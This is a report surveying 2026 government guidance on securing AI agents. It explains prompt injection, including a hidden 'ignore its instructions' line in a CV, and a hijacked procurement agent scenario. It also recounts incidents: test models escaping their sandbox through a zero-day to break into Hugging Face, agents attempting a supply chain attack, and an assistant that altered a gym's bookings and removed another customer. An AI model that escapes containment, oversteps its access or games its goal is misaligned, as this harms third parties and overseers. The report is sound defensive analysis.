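In the agencies' longest privilege scenario, an organisation has an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only once, at installation. The guidance has two remedies for this first mistake. One is least privilege, with the work divided among roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". A reader could open suppliers' emails and an actuator could submit payments, but neither could do both. The other remedy is to have a central program outside the agent check authorisation at every request.

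How much it helps to check every request depends on what the program checks. If the rule is that the procurement agent may approve payments, every payment passes, including the attacker's. The program has to check whether each payment has a matching order, whether the bank account is the one on file, and who asked for the payment. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes a real failure of this kind at Meta, where the support assistant changed the recovery email address on accounts without verifying that the person in the chat owned the account. The assistant could call the function that made the change, and there was no further check. The article recommends putting the decision in a layer of software that nothing in the chat can influence.

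Over time, other agents in the organisation start to rely on the procurement agent. If it reports that a supplier is approved, the agent that schedules payments accepts this. The agencies recommend that agents prove their identities to each other with mutual TLS, a protocol in which both ends of a connection present a cryptographic certificate. That would expose an impostor, but here the procurement agent is genuine and its message is false, so their advice to confirm critical outputs against several sources is more useful. The payment agent could look up the supplier in a register that the procurement agent can't edit.

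Next, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and "inherits" the agent's privileges. The agencies don't explain how, which matters because different controls stop different versions of the attack. Suppose the tool converts currencies and runs on the same machine as the agent. If it can read the agent's keys, the attacker can copy them. Short-lived credentials, which expire when the job is complete, limit how long the copies work, and isolating the tool prevents it from reading the keys.

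The attacker could instead make the converter return text that instructs the agent to pay an invoice. The agent would then use its own valid credentials, so it wouldn't matter how soon they expired. Checking the tool's responses, which the agencies also recommend, helps in this case. A currency converter should return a number, and ordinary software can reject anything else. The agencies' list of approved tools and versions would catch a tampered copy that the organisation installs itself. It may not catch a break-in at a supplier that runs the converter on its own servers, because the version number might not change.

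The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. The agencies recommend human approval before any high-impact action, and they want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions qualify. They would also require several agents to agree on high-stakes actions. The extra agents may add less protection than expected if they run on the same model, because one malicious text may fool all of them. The Gray Swan competition also showed that attacks on one model often work on others.

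In this scenario, the human check can fail even if the employee carefully compares the payment with the contract, because the attacker can first change the contract to match. The organisation therefore has to protect the contracts too, either by denying the agent permission to edit them or by having someone approve every change. Requiring a person to confirm new bank details with the supplier by telephone would probably help more than any other measure, because it works however the attacker got in.

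Finally, the audit logs look normal. They would still look normal if every agent had its own identity, as the agencies recommend, because the log would correctly record that the procurement agent approved a payment, which is its job. The agencies also recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and keeping the logs where agents can't write to them. From these records, an investigator could see that the agent approved the payment immediately after an unusually long reply from the currency converter.

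### Advice from design to operation

The six agencies sort their practices by stage and say which readers each stage is mainly for.

| Stage | Main readers | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Set an order of priority among instructions; build in points where a person can watch, interrupt or undo the agent's work; use several overlapping defences |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Train and test agents against attacks in simulated settings; filter inputs; vet outside components; make it possible to return to an earlier version |
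| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Work out the likely threats; start with little access and autonomy; have the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain; isolate high-risk agents |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor the agent's internal steps as well as its results; grant special access only when needed; check whether the agent can get around its safeguards |

Some of the advice is much more specific than these headings. The agencies want standard tool descriptions without persuasive language, because models choose tools by their descriptions and pick persuasively described ones more often. They want a person to review each request to delete logs before it goes through, a rule that would have stopped the insider in the firewall example. For evaluations, they recommend giving an agent the same prompt several times to bring out its full range of behaviour. CAISI's hijacking test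 supports this, since attacks succeeded more often when staff repeated them.

Other recommendations are harder to carry out. The agencies advise using "interpretability tools", which are meant to explain a model's inner workings, to ensure that operators can observe the reasoning behind an agent's decisions, but no tool can yet ensure this.

The agencies don't rank the practices they recommend or estimate their cost, so a small company with one part-time security specialist gets the same list as a defence ministry. The closest they come to suggesting a starting point is an appendix of measures that organisations should have in place before introducing agents, including strong authentication, a sealed-off environment and a tested incident response plan. Much of the appendix is standard security work, and a company that hasn't done it probably has more urgent security problems than those posed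 by agents.

The *Cyber Intelligence Quarterly Briefing* (2026) from TECHNATION, Canada's technology industry association, calls the joint guidance its current baseline and sets out a shorter list of five rules for accounts that belong to software. Each account needs a named human owner, access limited to a task, credentials that expire quickly, human approval for high-impact actions and continuous monitoring. TECHNATION says the agencies make the same five points, but its ownership rule is stricter because it would cancel any credential whose owner nobody can name, while the agencies ask more generally for clear responsibility.

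TECHNATION also cites Verizon's 2026 report, which found that organisations expanding their use of AI-driven identities had a breach rate of 43%, against 11% for the rest. The gap fits the agencies' concern about identity but doesn't prove that agents caused the breaches. Organisations that adopt AI quickly may also be larger, more attractive to attackers or better at noticing break-ins.

The agencies advise organisations to give an agent more autonomy in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to go further. Yet they write elsewhere that the limits of current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", and that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. A good evaluation result is therefore only a weak reason to extend an agent's access.

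### The research the agencies want

The agencies make better evaluations a high priority for researchers and security specialists. Existing tests can give different results when the wording changes slightly or the scenario changes, and they only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies ask for test data from more fields of work and more realistic settings, and they ask organisations to share their results.

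The agencies also want more information about real threats. They say existing catalogues of attacks focus on weaknesses in language models, while industry reports focus on the misuse of AI platforms, so both may miss attacks unique to agents. This criticism is partly out of date, because they direct it at a 2025 OWASP list for language models, while their own further reading includes OWASP's newer list for agents.

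The agencies' most distinctive proposal is to use System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, and they refer readers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for details. STPA starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and maps who or what controls each process, whereas many traditional methods look for parts that could break. Analysts then ask when a control action would be dangerous, for instance because someone gives the command in the wrong situation, at the wrong time or not at all.

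For the procurement agent, the loss might be money sent to a criminal, and the control action is approving a payment. Approval is dangerous when the bank details have changed and nobody has confirmed them, or when it relies on another agent's report that nobody has checked. Analysts can find both conditions without assuming that any component is faulty, so the method suits systems whose model, tool and payment service may each work as designed. A companion method, CAST, applies the same thinking to past incidents.

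The agencies pay little attention to private individuals who run agents on their own accounts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), based on discussions among thirty experts from universities, industry and government, focuses on those users. The more permissions people give an agent, the more exposed they become, and the experts found that nobody had yet examined agents systematically from the user's side. The joint guidance offers little practical help to someone who has connected an agent to a personal bank account and mailbox, because that person, unlike an organisation, has no staff to review the agent's access every month.

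### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also report, in the guidance's first sentence, that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". They don't say whether organisations should stop using those agents.

The two statements are compatible if the risk depends on the task rather than the sector. A power company could use an agent to sort suggestions from staff without endangering the electricity supply. But it is hard to see how an agent could support a mission-critical capability and do only low-risk work. The agencies' own scenarios involve agents that approve payments, manage customers' accounts and install software across a company, and their practices include special controls for high-stakes actions. Nobody would need those controls if everyone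 followed the low-risk rule, so the agencies evidently expect many organisations will not follow it.

The guidance also varies in how strictly it limits agents to low-risk tasks. In the introduction, the agencies allow only such tasks, but in the conclusion they tell organisations to begin with them, and in the deployment advice they describe how to increase an agent's access. In its announcement, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advised organisations both to deploy agents in steps and to limit them to low-risk tasks. CDO Magazine (2026) described low-risk uses as the starting point. The limit is best read as temporary, to be relaxed as evaluations and standards improve, but the agencies give no test for deciding when that has happened.

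The agencies also don't define "low-risk", and the procurement scenario shows why a definition would be difficult. The attacker got in through a tool that everyone considered low-risk, and the tool was dangerous only because of the access the agent had. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is a better basis for a decision than the name of the task.

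If companies follow the rule strictly, agents lose much of their appeal. An ordinary script can often do repetitive, well-defined jobs more cheaply and predictably, and the agencies themselves suggest considering other solutions or dropping low-value processes. Agents have an advantage in jobs that nobody has fully specified, but many valuable jobs of that sort involve sensitive data or consequential decisions. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* sums up the advice as using agents only where strictly necessary. That goes a little beyond the agencies' wording, but a company that applied all their cautions would probably use agents that sparingly.

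The rule matters especially to lawyers because so much of their work involves confidential information. LLRX's *Prompt injection: what lawyers considering agentic AI must know* (2026) endorses the guidance as a clear account of the right approach and questions whether lawyers should entrust their practice to software whose vendors still warn of attacks.

AI developers take a more permissive view. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, accepts that some users are more skilled, more tolerant of risk, and better placed to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. The forum's members sell agents, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Skill helps users choose permissions and notice trouble, but it can't reliably stop a model from following a stranger's instructions. The agencies'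 rule is the safer default for organisations that can't judge their own skill, which probably includes most organisations now buying their first agent.

The governments behind the guidance also want companies to use AI. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, introduced the document with a statement that his agency supports American adoption of AI. Four of the six agencies recommend AI for detecting threats and responding to attacks in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*. By late June the Five Eyes were urging companies to adopt AI, according to *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026). Using AI to defend a network is rarely a low-risk or non-sensitive task, so a security manager could reasonably ask which advice takes priority when the AI is an agent.

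### Agents within ordinary cyber security

The agencies argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, since they run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many familiar threats. They therefore advise organisations to protect agents within existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* treats this as the central message. The procurement scenario supports this view, because least privilege, divided duties and confirmation of new bank details all predate AI. Most respondents to CAISI's request for information had also wanted to extend existing frameworks.

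Forrester, a research and advisory firm, welcomes the guidance but draws the opposite lesson from it. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, the firm says that existing security frameworks "are not sufficient" for agents and presents this as the starting point for both the agencies and Forrester's own framework, AEGIS. AEGIS has 39 controls in six domains, and Forrester claims that the guidance matches them almost point for point. The firm has an interest in finding a gap that its framework can fill. If the match is as close as Forrester claims, AEGIS must also consist largely of familiar principles.

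Forrester has a point, and the agencies concede much of it elsewhere in the document. They admit that controls designed for people don't always work for agents, security tools for agents have gaps, the relevant standards are immature, and examining components one at a time isn't enough. An annual review of an employee's access, for example, relies on the employee's judgement being much the same in six months, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight when its vendor installs a new model.

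Patching is another ordinary process that works less well for AI agents. An opinion piece in SC Media discusses an indirect prompt injection flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Capsule Security, the firm that coordinated the disclosure in April 2026, called this highly unusual for a prompt injection in an agent platform. Security teams normally close the case once they have installed the patch for a numbered flaw, but this patch blocked one route for stealing data and left the underlying problem in place.

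The piece traces that problem to the confused deputy, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write to a directory of billing records, and a user who lacked that permission overwrote the billing files by directing the compiler's output there. The compiler had no bug in the usual sense.

Hardy's case supports the agencies' argument as much as it supports Forrester's. The problem is old enough to belong to ordinary cyber security, but the usual practice of finding and patching flaws does not remove it. The agencies are right that the existing security department should be responsible for agents, because it already controls the accounts, logs and networks that agents use, though it will need to change some of its methods. None of the six agencies appears to have replied publicly to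 Forrester or the other commentators.

### Where prompt injection fits

Prompt injection, the leading concern in the comments to CAISI, is not one of the five categories. The agencies mention it by name five times in about 30 pages. Three of the mentions describe it as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, a danger of reading outside sources such as web search results, and a way to manipulate an agent's behaviour. The other two are in the advice on arranging and filtering the model's input.

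There is a good case for this arrangement because it emphasizes limiting the damage, as the UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, had recommended in December 2025. Prompt injection also causes problems in several of the categories, so a separate category for it would overlap with the others.

The joint guidance lacks the NCSC's warning that a complete fix may never come. The agencies say only that strong controls on input can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also recommend that agents consider how trustworthy each source is when making decisions. To do this, a model must separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, which the NCSC said language models have no built-in way to do. A reader who knows only the joint guidance could easily rely too much on a good filter and a clear order of priority among instructions.

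Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, is much more direct in a general comment quoted in *Agentic AI and Security*: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The results of the Gray Swan competition are consistent with his claim. An AI company that LLRX quotes puts it more mildly, calling prompt injection an open challenge that it expects to work on for years.

The missing category also matters in practice, because reviewers tend to examine an agent's permissions one by one. A customer service agent may need to read incoming email, look up customers' records and send replies. Each permission is necessary for the job, so each passes review. Together, they allow a stranger's email to make the agent look up another customer's record and send it to the stranger. A chapter on prompt injection could have warned about this combination and suggested safeguards, such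 as letting the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote.

### The Canadian edition

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July 2026 and modified it on 10 September. It has the same five categories and, apart from Canadian formatting, the same sentence limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also has the same opening statement about critical infrastructure and defence, so the tension between that statement and the limit remains.

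The Canadian edition defines agents slightly more narrowly, as relying on a large language model (LLM) rather than on "an AI model, such as an LLM", the original wording. This makes little practical difference because both editions focus on LLM-based agents. The Canadian edition also advises organisations to adopt agents "cautiously", where the original has "with security in mind".

The table of contents in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* goes from the recommended practices to the conclusion, with no entry for the original's chapter on future risks or its appendix of prerequisites. The introduction still contains a promise of recommendations on future threats. The centre recommends the original, where Canadian organisations can find the prerequisites.

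## Advisories that national agencies have issued on their own

The Canadian edition stays close to the joint text, but the British and Australian agencies have gone well beyond it in their own publications. Most of these followed a specific incident, such as a break-in by an AI company's test models or an assistant's tampering with a gym's bookings. Germany and France have jointly published design principles, and China's emergency response centre has issued a warning about the open-source agent OpenClaw.

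### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

The NCSC published a post in December 2025 to correct a misunderstanding rather than to respond to an incident. Its technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C, wrote the post after noticing that many security professionals with a background in web applications assumed prompt injection worked like SQL injection. The post is for those professionals and covers the attack technique in general rather than its use against a particular product. The NCSC considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because people who accept it may rely on defences that don't work.

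Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website asks for a customer's surname, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever the customer types into a command to list the orders under that name. If a visitor types "Smith or 1 equals 1", with the right punctuation, the condition is true for every order, because 1 always equals 1, and the database lists them all.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap where the surname belongs, and the database determines what the command will do before it receives the visitor's text. The database then searches for a customer called "Smith or 1 equals 1" and finds none.

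In the NCSC's example of prompt injection, a recruiter uses a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A developer could put the CV in a separate field, but the software would still join the fields into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The model predicts each next token from everything that came before, without determining what the command is before it reads the CV.

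Another difficulty comes from the task itself rather than from how models work internally. A database only has to match a surname, but a model has to interpret the CV, whose content is supposed to affect the score. A sentence about ten years' experience should raise the score and an instruction to approve the candidate should not, but both are plain English in the same document, and no punctuation rule distinguishes them.

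The NCSC advises developers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to each of the model's tools. If an attacker could do more than the organisation can tolerate, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

The most useful design rule in the post comes from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that sorts a company's email would lose the ability to search the mailbox as soon as it opened a stranger's message, because the stranger couldn't search the mailbox either. The agent could still summarise the message, but it couldn't look up the invoice that an honest supplier was asking about, so the rule also blocks some legitimate work. The rule is as strict as Singapore's taint tracing, and for the same reason.

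The NCSC has less confidence in filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Marking outside text as data, such as with XML tags, makes injection harder. The NCSC advises buyers to be wary of products said to stop prompt injection and to prefer vendors who can explain how they reduce it.

Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may reveal their early attempts before one succeeds. Attempts that never reach a tool won't be revealed this way. If the model ignores the instructions in the first ten malicious emails and follows those in the eleventh, the log may show ten ordinary summaries before the theft.

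The NCSC fears that prompt injection will cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and a decade of breaches then led to better defaults. Those breaches declined because programmers had a complete fix to adopt. The NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have one, so the new wave could last longer.

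### The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May 2026 the NCSC accompanied the joint guidance with a short post advising organisations to start small and plan for failure. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, a government-backed safety assessment in July identified 19 cases, across 10 test runs, in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply chain attack on an open-source software project, targeting code that other people's programs rely on. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of harm.

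The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped test models a "serious reminder" of the risks, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026).

*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC published its advice as a blog post on 20 August and is working on formal guidance to replace it. The August advice is mainly for organisations that build environments in which agents work with a lot of autonomy. The December post was about outsiders who mislead a model, while the August advice covers agents that do something unintended for any reason, including a badly worded instruction from their owner. An organisation can therefore use it without first deciding whether it is more worried about attackers or accidents.

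The first step is to decide how much autonomy the agent needs. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action beforehand. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the actions. Having a human on the loop works only if the person can keep up with the agent. A person can watch an agent that rewrites one web page every ten minutes, but not one that sends 500 emails in a minute.

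The NCSC also wants owners to write down "red lines" that the agent must not cross and to specify when it should stop and ask. An agent may take instructions literally, and it may lose some of them over a long task. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compresses older material to make room. If the compressed version leaves out a line such as "do not contact customers", the model no longer has that instruction. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but it warns owners not to rely on prompts alone. Removing the tool that contacts customers prevents the agent from using it even if the instruction is lost.

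### Sandboxes, credentials and the off switch

Much of the August advice is about the sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent can reach. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the sandbox's five boundaries, which cover where the code runs, network connections, actions on the machine itself, identities and credentials, and data. The NCSC calls everything within these boundaries the agent's "blast radius", meaning what a failure could damage.

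For the network boundary, the NCSC sets out four levels. The examples of remaining risk below are illustrations and not the NCSC's own.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on the internet | It sends customer records to a stranger's server |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It puts the records on a public page of an approved site |
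| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | It deletes or corrupts files inside the sandbox |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs in the sandbox too | The same, although no data goes to a model provider |

An agent that answers email can work at level 3 or 4 only if another program fetches and sends its messages, so many office agents will end up at level 2. Heaton argues that level 2 closes the route by which an agent with read-only access could leak private data. That is true for servers the attacker owns, but too optimistic if the approved list includes a site where anyone can open an account. Heaton is right that read-only agents need network limits, because requesting a web page can confirm something or start a password reset, so an agent without write permission can still change things.

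Where a list is too crude, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the network and prompts a person to approve unusual connections. A proxy can also protect credentials by adding the key after a request leaves the agent, so a hijacked agent can't copy the key and pass it on. The agent could still misuse the service through the proxy while it is running, so the NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires.

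A second scale covers the computer the agent runs on, from sharing it with other programs without isolation to having dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit flaws in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each is configured correctly. For the riskiest work it prefers a disconnected environment, with the tools and information downloaded beforehand.

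Owners should be able to "pull the plug" at once, and the NCSC notes that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough. They may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. It makes sense to cut both because, although the agent can't plan another step without the model, a script it wrote and started earlier will keep running.

The NCSC also makes two unusual suggestions. It advises organisations to run early experiments in office hours, when staff can notice problems, and to move to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. It also wants outsiders to be able to trace an agent's activity to its owner, for instance by looking up an internet address. Unlike most security advice, which protects the organisation that follows it, this measure helps outsiders whose systems the agent reaches. The summer's incidents had shown that they need this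 help.

### Australia's notes of July 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), whose cyber security centre led the joint guidance, published two notes on agents in July. The first is about agents as tools of cyber defence, and Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026) dates it to 13 July. ASD (2026) wanted Australian organisations to understand the effect of harnesses, which it had seen become more important and more widely available.

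ASD says a harness can also check results and coordinate several agents. For example, one agent might propose a security flaw, a second dispute it and a third try to prove it. Microsoft's MDASH coordinates more than 100 specialised agents in roughly this way. ASD cites benchmark results as evidence that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and concludes that a mid-range model in a capable harness can match the best models. Companies can therefore defend themselves well without access to the most advanced systems. Attackers can use the same harnesses to find and exploit flaws, so ASD thinks defenders will gain the advantage only if they adopt the tools at least as fast as attackers do and fix the flaws they find.

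Four of the five harnesses that ASD lists come from companies it consulted on the note: Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list is a useful guide to what exists, but buyers shouldn't treat it as an independent comparison. Britain's NCSC is more guarded about defensive agents. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can, though they can still do a lot with it. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's server, while a defender's agent that crashes the server causes the outage it was supposed to prevent.

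The second note followed on 24 July. OpenAI had tested the maximum hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. According to ASD (2026), the models left the test environment to obtain the solution. They reached the internet partly through a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw) in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally, then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

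ASD stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test didn't reflect normal use. That is a fair point about the models' hacking skill, but it is less reassuring about their use of a shortcut. Nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face; they did so because the solution was there. Switching the safeguards back on would make that method harder but wouldn't change the incentive to take a shortcut.

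The note covers agents in general and is for government and businesses of all sizes. Most of its eight recommendations are familiar from the joint guidance, including human approval for sensitive actions, regular red teaming and checks on third-party tools. Isolation is most relevant to the escape. Tighter permissions alone might not have prevented it, because the models got out partly through a previously unknown flaw. A month later, the NCSC recommended several layers of isolation for this situation.

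ASD also advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy and privileges as their confidence grows. This advice clearly treats low-risk tasks as a starting point for organisations, whereas the earlier joint guidance was inconsistent about whether to start with such tasks or use agents only for them.

### The gym booking

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had tampered with a gym's booking system to get its user places in classes. The assistant made unapproved changes to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

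ASD (2026) responded the next day with a reminder for individuals, businesses and government. It classified the incident as specification gaming. The assistant achieved its goal of getting a place in a class, but the user presumably also wanted it to follow the gym's rules and leave other customers alone. People rarely state such conditions because another person would take them for granted.

This counts as a security incident by the usual test because someone altered the gym's records without permission, although nobody attacked the assistant. There was no hidden text or stolen password, and a perfect defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. The victims were the gym and the customer on the waiting list, neither of whom had chosen to use an agent.

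Least privilege is also harder to apply here than in the joint guidance's examples. If the assistant worked through the user's own gym account, as a booking assistant normally would, the user had given it no more access than the task needed. The excess access came from the gym's software, which allowed changes that an ordinary customer shouldn't have been able to make. Only the gym or its software supplier could fix that. ASD therefore addressed online services as well as users, warning that agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. It advised software developers to scan their products for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

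ASD gives individuals stricter advice than it gives organisations. It says they should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should review and approve what the agent does, particularly when it deals with other people or outside services. Booking a gym class looks like a low-risk task, so the first rule would probably not have stopped this user. Approval would have helped only if the assistant had shown the intermediate steps, because a user who would approve "Book Tuesday's class?" would probably refuse "Remove another customer from the waiting list?"

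The incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. ASD relied on the ABC's report and added no findings about how the assistant made the changes. The case is still valuable because it happened to a real business, while the joint guidance gave only hypothetical examples of specification gaming.

### Harnesses and test environments

In September, ASD addressed harnesses again, this time as a source of risk. ASD says its announcement is meant to help readers understand how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk in agentic systems. Every agent has a harness, whatever its model or vendor. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that ASD urges controls in the harness.

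The headline is blunter than anything in the joint guidance, which ASD had led only four months earlier and which described controls on input as a partial remedy. It brings the Australian position close to the NCSC's and explains the interest in the harness, the software that carries out the model's requests. If nobody can make the model refuse every malicious instruction, the harness is the next place to stop an attack. The harness can track which tool the model has requested and what it read beforehand, so the developer can program it to refuse a combination, such as opening an outsider's file and then sending a payment. But because the harness controls access to all the tools, a developer's error there can expose every one of them at once.

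ASD's next publication, *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November), covers tests like the one that reached Hugging Face. It is for organisations that test the hacking abilities of models and agents or try them out for cyber defence. It concentrates on tests in which the agent can run code or use credentials and networks, and on those in which the testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It is mainly for the senior people who authorise such tests.

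ASD recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, issuing credentials that can be revoked quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. Rehearsal matters because an untested procedure may depend on a system the agent has already disabled or on a person who is unavailable. Like the NCSC, ASD cautions against relying on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. The publication doesn't cover agents in everyday operation, so a company with an email agent still needs the joint guidance.

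Australia's civilian AI bodies have looked at the risks that arise when agents from different organisations interact. In August the Australian AI Safety Institute reported on these risks, and the National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* gives businesses practical advice based on that work. The advice is that a company whose agent connects to anonymous people, or to their services or agents, should assume that someone may attack or manipulate it. The company should limit what the agent can reach inside the organisation and use agreed standards for the connection. The advice for agents that read email from strangers is similar, but another agent can reply and adapt its approach during the exchange.

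### Germany and France: zero trust for language models

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and ANSSI, the French national cyber security agency, jointly wrote *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026). Its stated aim is to make IT professionals aware of the difficulties in deploying such systems. The paper covers systems built on large language models in general, not only agents, and applies the established zero-trust approach to security instead of responding to one product or incident.

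Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an intruder is already inside the network. It replaced an approach in which many organisations guarded the edge of their network and trusted whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around freely. NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a notice from a German federal coordination centre, traces zero trust to the "assume breach" idea and describes its core as minimal rights for every entity in the infrastructure.

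An agent that books business trips, for example, needs passport numbers from the personnel system. In a network that trusts insiders, that system answers any request from the agent, so hidden instructions on a hotel's web page could make the agent collect every employee's passport number. Under zero trust, the personnel system checks each request and releases a passport number only if the agent has an open booking for that employee, so a hijacked agent cannot collect the rest.

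ANSSI highlights three recommendations: limit the system's access rights, make its decision-making transparent, and keep critical decisions under human supervision. The travel example shows how limiting access rights works. It also shows why human supervision is necessary, since the agent can still pass on the one number it legitimately obtained, and no check on its identity or rights would stop this.

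Transparency is the hardest of the three to achieve. A model can explain its decision, but an attacker may have misled the model, so its explanation can also be false. A log of the model's inputs and tool calls is more dependable because ordinary software writes it.

Assuming a breach suits language models particularly well. It is a precaution in an ordinary network, where there may be no intruder, but an agent that reads outside material takes in an attacker's text whenever it opens a page containing it. BSI draws a similar conclusion in a separate guide to evasion attacks, including prompt injection, which use crafted input to make a working model misbehave. The guide is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that operate a ready-made model such as OpenAI's GPT. According to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting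 LLMs*, its countermeasures include filtering, zero trust and monitoring for anomalies. They make attacks harder to carry out and less harmful but don't guarantee immunity.

Syrko Kulas of the Cyberagentur, Germany's agency for cyber security research, argues that organisations must treat agent-based systems as security-critical from the outset, because such systems can trigger actions as well as recommend them. In practice, this would mean reviewing their security before the first trial, whereas new office software is often reviewed only after staff have come to depend on it.

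### China's warnings about OpenClaw

China's emergency response centre, CNCERT, concentrated on OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It connects to chat applications such as WhatsApp, reads and writes files, manages calendars and searches the web, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's response team. The agent appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then became Moltbot and finally OpenClaw. Criminals used the Moltbot name to impersonate the project.

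China issued its alert of 10 March 2026 because OpenClaw had become popular. China Daily (2026) reports that downloads had surged and that the country's main cloud platforms all offered one-click installation. Liao and Chen (2026) write in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems.

CNCERT mainly criticized OpenClaw's default settings, which it called "extremely fragile". The agent needs extensive access to a computer, so an attacker who finds a way in can easily take over the whole machine. One-click installation adds to the risk because it lets people with little technical knowledge set up an agent and can copy the same weak settings to thousands of machines. Cloud servers are also often reachable from anywhere, while home computers usually sit behind a router that blocks uninvited connections.

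The centre also warned that prompt injection through web pages could make the agent leak sensitive information (The Hacker News, 2026). ForkLog's *China's Cyber Centre Warns of OpenClaw Risks Amidst National Surge* lists prompt injection among the major issues. TechNode (2026) adds stolen credentials, accidental deletion of data and "plugin poisoning", meaning malicious add-ons that the user installs to give the agent new abilities. Researchers had also disclosed several flaws of medium to high severity in the software.

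These risks need different remedies. The developers can change the default settings and repair the disclosed flaws, which protects users who update from those particular problems. Vetting add-ons is slower but possible. Even then, prompt injection will remain a risk, and so will accidental deletion, which requires no attacker. Users who have installed every update may therefore feel safer than they are, given the agent's access to their computer.

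CNCERT followed the alert with guidelines on 22 March, issued jointly with the Cyberspace Security Association of China. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that they contain separate recommendations for individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers, and that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet. Including cloud providers was sensible because a provider that changes its one-click installation protects every later customer, including those who would not read advice for individuals or know how to act on it.

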